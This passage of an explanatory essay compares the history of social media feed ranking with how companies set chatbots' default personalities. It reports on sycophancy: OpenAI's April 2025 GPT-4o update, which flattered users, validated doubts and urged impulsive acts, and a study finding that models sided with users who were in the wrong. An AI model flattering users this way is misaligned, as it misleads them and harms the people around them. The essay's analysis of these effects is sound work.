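# What the history of social media feeds teaches about default personalities for chatbots

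## Feeds, defaults and chatbot personality: terms and dates

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening a social media app such as Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter). For about twenty years, the companies that run these apps have decided how to order the posts for people who never change a setting. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by how much that person is predicted to engage with each one, where engagement means measured use of the product, such as clicks, likes, comments, time spent and return visits. Twitter and Instagram began with chronological order and switched to ranking in 2016. Facebook also ended up with ranking, but by a less direct route.

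Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, now face a similar decision, because many users ask questions without saying what manner they want. A chatbot's default personality is the tone and dispositions it shows when the user has not asked for a particular manner, including how warm it is and how readily it agrees, praises or objects. The history of feeds is a natural place to look for guidance because it is long and researchers have studied it closely, but the comparison is imperfect because a feed arranges messages that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own.

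A default is the setting that applies to a user who changes nothing. This definition leaves open how long a change lasts. In January 2023 Twitter split the home screen of its iPhone app into a ranked tab and a newest-first tab, and the app opened on the ranked one at every launch, according to Android Central's *Twitter now defaults to a TikTok-style feed nobody asked for* (2023). Two weeks later, Fortune (2023) reported, the company changed its website to reopen on the tab the user had last open. Both tabs stayed the same, but the default became much weaker because people who preferred the newest posts no longer had to select that tab on every visit.

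### How a ranked feed orders posts

A chronological feed shows the posts from the accounts a person follows, sorted by time. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, notes in a guide to recommendation algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter users before 2016 also saw whatever the accounts they followed had retweeted, and that people usually mean this mixture when they speak of a chronological feed. Other users' choices therefore determined much of what appeared in the feed, though not its order.

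Ranking means giving each available post a number and sorting by that number, highest first. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the process from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same pipeline across the large platforms. Automated filters first remove prohibited types of post. A quick, rough selection then cuts the remaining posts, possibly millions, to about 500, and a more precise model scores those. A last pass adjusts the order so that one author or news story does not fill the screen. The user sees the top of the resulting list.

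In its basic form the score is a weighted sum:

score of a post for a user = the sum, over all the actions counted, of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this user takes that action on this post)

An invented platform counts only two actions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 15 for a comment. Post A is a holiday photo. The model predicts a 10% chance of a like from the user and a 1% chance of a comment, so the post scores 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25. Post B is a complaint about parking, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, so it scores 1 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49. The platform ranks B above A, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

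The order of the two posts here depends on the weight given to comments. At a weight of 3 the posts tie at 0.13 each, and at any lower weight A comes first. So the order can change even if the users, the posts and the quality of the predictions stay the same. A weight can also be negative. Suppose the platform gives a tap on "not interested" a weight of −30, and the chance of that tap is 1% for B and zero for A. B's score drops to 0.19 and A leads again.

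Machine learning models produce the probabilities. Companies train these models on records of past behaviour, solely to predict accurately. Roughly, the models estimate how a user will treat a post from how similar users treated similar posts. The weights reflect what the company values. Staff can set them by hand, as Facebook's engineers did for each kind of interaction, or use an optimiser to find the weights that most improve a slower-moving measure, such as the share of users who come back. Either way, staff have to keep revisiting the weights, because a redesign can change what an action means. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a bigger "like" button, which more people press, so a like becomes weaker evidence that anyone valued the post.

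Twitter released its recommendation code in 2023. It published the weights separately because it changed them too often to keep them in the code. Narayanan, in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wrote that this was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. The formula was the standard one, which multiplies the probability of each user action by a weight and adds the results. Twitter also had to choose which actions to count. The formula apparently ignored whether a user would pause over a tweet while scrolling, and it gave heavy weight to the chance of negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet".

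The rule has stayed the same even as the engineering around it has changed. When X published new code in January 2026, the trade outlet PPC Land reported that the company had removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning every input that programmers had specified themselves, and left the predictions to a large neural network. But xAI, the sister company that hosts the code, published a description of the feed that May in which the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

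Platforms use engagement to rank posts because likes and comments come back within seconds, for every post on the screen. A platform may want satisfied users, returning users and advertising revenue, but it has no good way to trace any of these to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Such a score is a stand-in for what the companies want, and they know it. Thorburn and colleagues found no real platform that ranks by engagement alone. The formulas also include terms that push a post up or down for other reasons, such as a classifier marking it as likely to be low-quality news.

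### When the defaults changed

Facebook switched between algorithmic and chronological feeds more than once, whereas Twitter and Instagram roughly fit the common account of a single switch from chronological to algorithmic. According to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009), the News Feed started in 2006 as an algorithmic selection of friends' most interesting activity, gradually moved towards a real-time stream during 2008, and became one by default in March 2009. Seven months later Facebook put a popularity-sorted view first again. Facebook (2006) had described the original product as a constantly updating list that highlighted relevant information about friends, which fits Adweek's account but doesn't explain how the selection worked. VentureBeat (2006) covered the launch on 5 September of that year.

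The October 2009 version was easy to explain. Facebook's *Simplifying the Stream* (2009), a notice to outside developers, described a home page divided into a News Feed of popular stories, which an algorithm chose partly by counting likes and comments, and a Live Feed of recent ones. A product manager told the Associated Press that a post with comments or likes from ten mutual friends was important to the reader (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook tweaks home page based on feedback*). Facebook still didn't use machine learning to order posts in 2010. Its formula that year, EdgeRank, combined a hand-programmed estimate of how much the user wanted to hear from the poster with a fixed weight for the type of item (photos above text, for example), and ranked items lower as they aged. Narayanan describes the result as roughly newest-first, with exceptions for people the user was close to. "Ranked" has therefore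 meant quite different things, and a ranked Facebook feed probably differed much less from a chronological one in 2010 than it did later.

Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in two steps. On 10 February 2016 it offered ranking as an option, which Chapman (2016) reported in *Twitter lets hot tweets rise to top of timelines*, amid warnings of a user revolt. Around 15 March it turned the feature on for everyone who had not switched it off. The Next Web's *Twitter is now turning on its new algorithmic timeline for everyone* (2016) and Morris's *Twitter’s Feed is No Longer Live* (2016) covered this second step. It is the one that matters for the history of defaults, because the feature was already five weeks old and only the default changed. Instagram also announced its own ranking on 15 March, in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016). By 7 June, when Owen (2016) wrote about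 it, every Instagram user had the ranked feed and nobody could switch back.

Twitter and Instagram later brought back chronological order as an option, but both apps still opened on the ranked feed. Engadget's *Twitter's chronological timeline button is here to stay* (2018) covered Twitter's version, and Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced Instagram's in *Control your Instagram Feed with Favorites and Following* (2022).

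| Date | Platform | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2006 | Facebook | Launches News Feed, a selection of friends' activity | VentureBeat; Adweek |
| March 2009 | Facebook | Makes a real-time stream the default | Adweek |
| 23 October 2009 | Facebook | Sorts News Feed by popularity; recent posts move to a separate Live Feed | Facebook; Ortutay |
| 10 February 2016 | Twitter | Offers a ranked timeline as an option | Chapman |
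| About 15 March 2016 | Twitter | Makes the ranked timeline the default | The Next Web; Morris |
| By 7 June 2016 | Instagram | Gives all users a ranked feed, announced on 15 March | Instagram; Owen |
| 18 December 2018 | Twitter | Adds a one-tap switch to the latest tweets, on iPhones first | Engadget |
| 23 March 2022 | Instagram | Adds two chronological views, Following and Favorites | Mosseri |
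| January 2023 | Twitter (now X) | Opens on a ranked "For you" tab, beside a chronological "Following" tab | Android Central |

The content of ranked feeds also changed. In 2016 Instagram promised that all the posts would still be there, only in a different order. By 2022 Mosseri was describing the home feed as a mix that included suggested posts, with more recommendations to come, and Twitter's "For you" tab of 2023 showed tweets from both friends and strangers. In a study of X that summer, Gauthier and colleagues found that, compared with the chronological tab, the ranked tab both reordered posts and added posts from accounts the user did not follow. An effect of the ranked tab may therefore come from the order, the added posts, or both.

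### Where a chatbot's personality comes from

A chatbot's manner comes from several stages of training and instruction, rather than from sorting a stock of posts. OpenAI described these stages in some detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after an update to ChatGPT went wrong.

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of writing. It can write a hotel manager's apology or an internet forum insult, and it has no settled manner of its own. The company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a broad set of example answers, some written by people and others by existing models. If the examples are polite, brief and slow to flatter, the model's answers tend to be too.

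In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model to make higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The scores used to rate answers are called reward signals, and OpenAI uses several at once. They cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's resulting behaviour.

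This is close to the arithmetic of the feed, as another invented example shows. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a shaky business plan, and the company adds up two signals, one for accuracy and one for user approval. A frank answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on approval, the frank answer wins by 1.15 to 1.05. If the company doubles the weight on approval, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Real training is messier than this, but OpenAI's account of its mistake has the same structure. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and one of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means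 telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company gives a trained model before the user's first message. The instructions might be to keep answers short or to avoid opening with praise. They adjust the dispositions the model acquired in training, and the company can rewrite them very quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the update to reduce the worst of the effect. On the Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

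Everything described so far produces the default personality. A preset is a ready-made personality that a user can pick instead, perhaps under a label such as "concise" or "friendly". A company can build one by adding a paragraph to the instructions the model receives. A user can also ask for a different personality by typing "be blunt with me" at the start of a conversation. Presets and requests both act on a model whose habits were already formed in training, so a preset called "blunt" may drop the pleasantries without objecting to bad plans as often as its name suggests.

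A platform applies its feed weights each time somebody opens the app, so a change made in the morning can reorder feeds by the afternoon. A chatbot's reward weights act during training and change the model itself. To undo their effects, the company has to train the model again or go back to an older version. Changing the system prompt is only a partial remedy. A default personality can still change over time, and OpenAI made five major updates aimed at ChatGPT's personality and helpfulness in the year after GPT-4o's launch.

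Feeds and default personalities also differ in how much they vary between users. An engagement-ranked feed applies one rule to everyone but gives each person a different result, because the probabilities it uses are specific to that person. A default personality is much closer to a single manner for everybody, shaped in training by the reactions of many users. If most users reward flattery, those who dislike it get flattery too, at least until they say so. Memory, the feature that carries details from a user's past conversations into new ones, makes this difference somewhat smaller. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

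### Why both products need a default

A company that runs a feed has to choose which posts to put first, because there are more posts than anyone reads. Instagram said in 2016 that people missed on average 70% of their feeds, and they mostly miss the posts at the bottom. Any order therefore favours some accounts over others. Newest-first order favours accounts that post all day over a friend who posts while the reader is asleep. It may still be the better rule, for instance because users can understand and predict it.

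A chatbot has the same problem in every sentence. When someone pastes in an essay and asks whether it is any good, the reply can begin with the strongest paragraph or with the contradiction on page two, but not both. A company that tried to remove all personality would have to decide what to remove, and many readers find a reply without warmth or encouragement cold, so the chatbot would still seem to have a personality.

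A company could ask each new user to pick a personality before the first conversation. It would still need a default for people who skip the question and for the many situations a short menu doesn't cover. For example, a user who chose "friendly" for help with recipes may come back a month later with a worrying medical result. The company would also have to decide which option to list first.

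## Deciding what the default should aim for

Most companies would say that a default should satisfy users, which is a reasonable goal. Since they can't observe satisfaction directly, they tune the default to a target they can count, such as the number of comments or thumbs-up ratings. The target may track satisfaction well when the company adopts it but much less well a year later, because engineers and publishers have spent that year finding ways to raise the number.

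### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and relatives. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, wrote that the company would predict which posts people would want to interact with. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but he said the time would be more valuable, because research had found that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

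Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook therefore had a reason to want more comments whether or not they did anyone any good.

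The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and its staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report based on leaked documents, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Staff also looked at experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write. These predictions measured the effect of feedback on posting rather than its meaning to people, so even an unpleasant comment would score well if it provoked someone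 into posting again.

At launch, a like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment needed only five different words to qualify. (An RSVP to an event was worth 15 points according to Metz and 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Before that adjustment, four five-word comments earned 120 points, whether they were insults or congratulations, while a hundred likes earned 100.

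The change worked by the company's own business measures, at least for a while. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved daily user numbers. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal note read by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Staff had already found in April 2018 that the new metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had picked 11 countries where the feed would mix MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team was judging this measure of meaningful interaction by how often it brought people back to the app, and concluded that optimising for it was no longer an effective way to increase the number of sessions.

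Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a reason to complain, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change. But a Facebook researcher found in November that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and websites and concluded that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed.

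Political parties made the same complaint. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the new ranking. This is weaker evidence than the surveys, since a party that has turned negative has a motive to blame the algorithm. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. None of these reports isolates the effect of the ranking change on politics. The user surveys bear more directly on the choice of target, because Facebook had adopted MSI to benefit its users, and those users were now saying that their feeds had declined.

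Anyone setting a target can probably learn most from what happened when staff proposed repairs. One component of the formula raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing this component for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other posts. According to her memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier to estimate what was good for users, yet a change that might be good for them now couldn't launch if it materially reduced MSI.

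Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced the weights of the emoji reactions, which Facebook cut in stages:

| Period | Like | Love, sad | Haha, wow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| During 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Facebook originally reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and so shows a stronger response. The angry face was the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes, but in 2019 data scientists found that it was much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. Zuckerberg had once encouraged people to use it to show dislike, but those who did were in effect asking for more of what they disliked. Staff proposed lower weights for some reactions in 2019, but managers dropped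 the plan at the last minute because they were wary of treating emotions differently.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline on the Post's story made readers think Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. The objection is fair, because Facebook gave all five reactions the same weight. It had decided to promote strong feeling, and that promoted anger too. After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to one internal document their activity on Facebook did not change. If the document is right, Facebook had kept that weight in its formula for about three years without gaining any activity from it.

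### YouTube's three targets

YouTube has changed its target more deliberately. In 2011 it chose its recommendations to get clicks. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge, described the results in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). A person looking for footage of a fight would see a thumbnail of a punch, click on it, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The person would then click on another video, and perhaps another, and YouTube's software counted each click as a success even when the video was a disappointment.

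On 15 March 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow remembered panicking briefly, until he saw that as many people were visiting as before and watching for longer. One caller said he had quit his job to make videos, which Goodrow considered misleading, and would now have to go back to work. In a post for video makers that year, YouTube said it took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers, and that longer viewing also created more opportunities for revenue. A target that suits both viewers and the business is attractive, but it makes it harder to notice when their interests diverge.

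People sometimes spend time on videos they don't value, for example late at night. *On YouTube's recommendation system* describes an employee who stayed up watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave four or five. Most people don't answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers, and it holds back some real answers to check the predictions. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that recommendations had focused on satisfaction since 2016. The same article describes two newer internal metrics, "quality watch time" and total time on the site.

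YouTube doesn't let satisfaction ratings decide everything either. The company notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it still doesn't want to recommend the video. It pays people to assess videos against published guidelines, trains a model on their judgements, and demotes whatever the model classes as borderline misinformation. YouTube already had a fairly careful measure of satisfaction when it began doing this in 2019. Americans' viewing of such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to then fell by 70%.

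### What people do and what they say they want

Surveys like YouTube's rest on a distinction between revealed preference, what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference, what they say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025).

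The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed would have shown each person, and covered the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Each participant then read all of the tweets, about twenty, in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about people on their own side and on the other side.

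The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Ranked tweets expressed more anger than chronological ones (by 0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the tweet author's political opponents (0.24). They left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other political side (0.17). Participants preferred the ranked tweets overall, but only by 0.06. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18.

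Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So the ranked feed did clearly better on time spent, barely better on what people said they wanted, and worse when the subject was politics. The study's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering a questionnaire about twenty tweets, one by one, is not much like scrolling. The study also captures a single moment. The field trials in a later section, which switched people's feeds for weeks, are a better guide to lasting effects on attitudes.

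One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by scoring each tweet 1 if the person surveyed said "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then keeping the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets each person saw. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because people's answers had filtered out some of the tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

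That is a real drawback, though it may be smaller than the test suggests. The researchers could only rearrange about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. They also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, which kept much of the benefit without showing people more tweets from their own side. This change works because the researchers added a value of their own to the users' answers, much as YouTube did with its flat-earth videos.

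### A model of conflicting preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation of why people's behaviour so regularly differs from their considered opinion. In its model, a platform wants to make its users as well off as possible but can see only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences. An impulsive part of them wants the next item now, and a considered part weighs up whether the time is well spent.

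A small invented version shows how this works. Anna opens an app that always puts one post she is really glad to see at the top, worth 10 to her. The other posts are worth nothing, and every post she reads costs her 1 in time. After each post there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next. Otherwise she stops, thinks, and closes the app. On average she reads 1 ÷ (1 − p) posts, so a visit is worth this much to her:

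value of a visit = 10 − 1 ÷ (1 − p)

When p is 0.5, she reads two posts and comes out 8 ahead. The company then makes the lower posts harder to resist. At p = 0.8 she reads five posts and comes out 5 ahead, and at 0.9 she reads ten and breaks even. If p goes any higher, her visits leave her worse off, and at some point when she is thinking clearly she deletes the app. The company's chart shows her reading more and more until then, when it drops to zero.

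The full model produces the same pattern. Some users get very little benefit from long sessions, and some changes steadily raise engagement until users quit "cold turkey." An A/B test that ended at ten posts would have shown a success.

Suppose Anna reads five posts because she has thought about it, and each is worth 4 to her. She ends up 15 ahead, compared with 5 ahead in the earlier case of five posts, yet the company's records of the two visits look identical. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that whether more engagement makes users better or worse off depends on the direction in which the platform changes its content, and they describe the conditions under which increasing engagement fails to help. More data of the same sort wouldn't solve the company's problem, because the company would still be recording only how many posts Anna read and not which part of her decided to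 read them.

Opening an app is more often a deliberate choice than reading one more post, though people sometimes unlock their phones without knowing why. Some researchers have therefore built recommenders that learn from when people return instead of from what they do during a visit.

The model also applies to chatbots, though the impulse that keeps people engaged may be the small pleasure of being told they are right rather than the urge to keep scrolling. A chatbot can also end its replies with phrasing that baits the user into sending another message, which a later section covers.

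### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the clearest case so far of a chatbot's target drifting, and the company described it in unusual detail. The update included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately. Using the ratings was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can also favour agreeable replies, and after the update the main reward signal no longer kept that tendency in check.

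OpenAI then ran four kinds of check on the candidate model. Automated evaluations of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, and the results suggested that they liked it.

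In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model informally for a while. Some of them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the test figures over the impressions of a few experts, and rolled the model out from Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, feedback and early use showed that something was wrong. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it on Monday.

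The A/B test could hardly have caught this. It compared the models on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the new model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will do well on a test that measures exactly that. Facebook was in a better position in 2018 in one respect, because its surveys measured something different from what its formula optimized for, and the company could see that the two disagreed.

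OpenAI drew much the same conclusion. It promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to test for sycophancy before release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing even when A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now heavily weight long-term satisfaction. That resembles YouTube's move from clicks to surveys, but it leaves open how OpenAI would measure satisfaction over months. Users disagreed about GPT-4o's manner, and some protested when OpenAI later withdrew the model altogether, as another section discusses.

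### When users prefer the flattering answer

Deciding what to aim for is harder for chatbots than for feeds. Clicks and scrolling are quick and half-conscious, so people would plausibly choose differently if asked. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply is already an answer to a question, so if people sincerely judge the flattering reply to be better, asking them more carefully will not help much.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they do. The study first measured how readily 11 leading models took the user's side, partly by using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all the chosen posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

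They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people each described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards participants answered questions on scales, mostly from 1 to 7.

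| Outcome, sycophantic against critical replies | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real conflicts, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | up 2.04 and 1.53 points (62% and 43%) | up 1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | down 1.45 and 1.03 points (28% and 21%) | down 0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but those figures are the ones to rely on because they come closest to ordinary use. Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest change, but it came from a single conversation. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, three quarters of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read sycophantic ones.

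People nevertheless preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live chat, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or honest. If OpenAI had replaced its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a careful questionnaire about quality, trust and willingness to return, the sycophantic model would have scored higher on every item.

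The study has no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. It compares a chatbot that approves of the user with one that disapproves, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. The critical version had instructions to find the user's conduct unacceptable whatever the user said, which no sensible company would ship. A default that said "you have a point about the money, but she may have felt excluded" might lose much less of the users' goodwill, or none. Cheng and colleagues also asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did, so the paper's statement that sycophancy drives engagement is a reasonable inference from what people said they would do.

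One experiment also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the harm came from the verdict in the replies. A company could therefore aim for a warm default and treat agreement as a separate matter. Making a chatbot sound less warm in response to complaints about sycophancy would probably not fix the problem.

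The results also give reason to doubt "long-term satisfaction" as a target. Suppose a man falls out with his brother, hears from a chatbot that he was right, and never apologises. He may remain satisfied with the chatbot for years. The rift harms his brother too, but a survey of the chatbot's users would miss that harm. To cover cases like this, the target has to include some judgement about what a good answer is, which can come from accuracy signals, written rules of behaviour and expert testers. Users' approval can then be one factor among several.

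### Advertising and subscriptions

How a company makes money affects which problems with its target it notices. Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020 came from selling its users' attention to advertisers, so it treated a fall in the number of comments as an emergency but left a fall in their quality to research memos. YouTube could show more advertisements when people watched for longer. Such a company can still decide to forgo engagement, but it faces the same decision every quarter.

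Subscriptions change the incentive but don't remove it. A subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power behind each reply, so it has little reason to prolong a conversation for its own sake. It needs the subscriber to renew, which favours a chatbot that solves people's problems but also one that is pleasant to talk to. If the 13% rise in people's stated willingness to return carries over into renewals, a subscription business has a motive for sycophancy too. Free users complicate this, because the company hopes to turn them into subscribers or show them advertisements.

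OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and its cheapest subscription. In its advertising principles, it commits to keeping answers independent of advertisers and to not optimising for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic announced the same month that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertisements. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short.

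Both companies had already disavowed engagement as a goal. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is. We return to such a person because of what they add to our lives, not out of compulsion.

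These commitments rule out the crudest target, time spent. They are less clear about return visits, a form of engagement that flattery seems likely to increase. Outsiders also can't easily check any of this without knowing the reward signals and their weights. Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall, and he seems to have meant it, but the formula still rewarded arguments.

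### How often engagement is a good guide

Engagement still has some value as a target. People mostly use things because they like them, and the same documents and studies contain a good deal of evidence for this. In a Facebook presentation from May 2018, which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, an employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". The employee called the evidence in favour of ranking extensive and nearly universal, and wrote that people liked ranked feeds more than chronological ones and used Facebook less as soon as ranking was turned off. Milli and colleagues' participants also preferred the ranked tweets, but only slightly.

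Some of the conflicts between engagement and quality also turned out to be smaller than the companies feared. YouTube reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid videos. Facebook lost no activity when it removed the angry reaction from its formula. A defender of engagement can fairly argue that both companies had been measuring it badly, and that a better or longer measurement would have led them to the better product.

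That defence fits cases like Anna's app, where engagement eventually collapsed and a patient company would have learned from it. It works less well where people never find out that they received a bad answer, or where the answer harms someone else. The evidence is also somewhat skewed, because a company is more likely to publicise a safety measure that didn't hurt its business than one it shelved because it would have. Stepanov's proposal is known only because of a leak. The same employee who thought ranking was probably good also argued that it had changed what friendship on Facebook meant. Because a good ranking hides the posts of people one doesn't care about, there is no downside to adding them as friends, and people then share less of their personal lives with the resulting crowd. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. A short A/B test would probably miss this kind of effect, since it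 depends on whole networks of people changing how they behave.

How well engagement shows that a chatbot has helped depends heavily on the task. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula can see within seconds whether it works, so a thumbs-up is good evidence, and a return the next week with another spreadsheet is better evidence still. The length of the conversation is poor evidence, because a chatbot that gets the formula right the first time has a shorter conversation than one that needs four attempts. Someone who asks whether to leave a marriage can't check the answer this way, and may not know for years whether the advice was good. A company could reasonably give users' ratings much more weight on the first kind of question than on the second, if it can tell the two apart.

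## Finding a baseline to compare the default with

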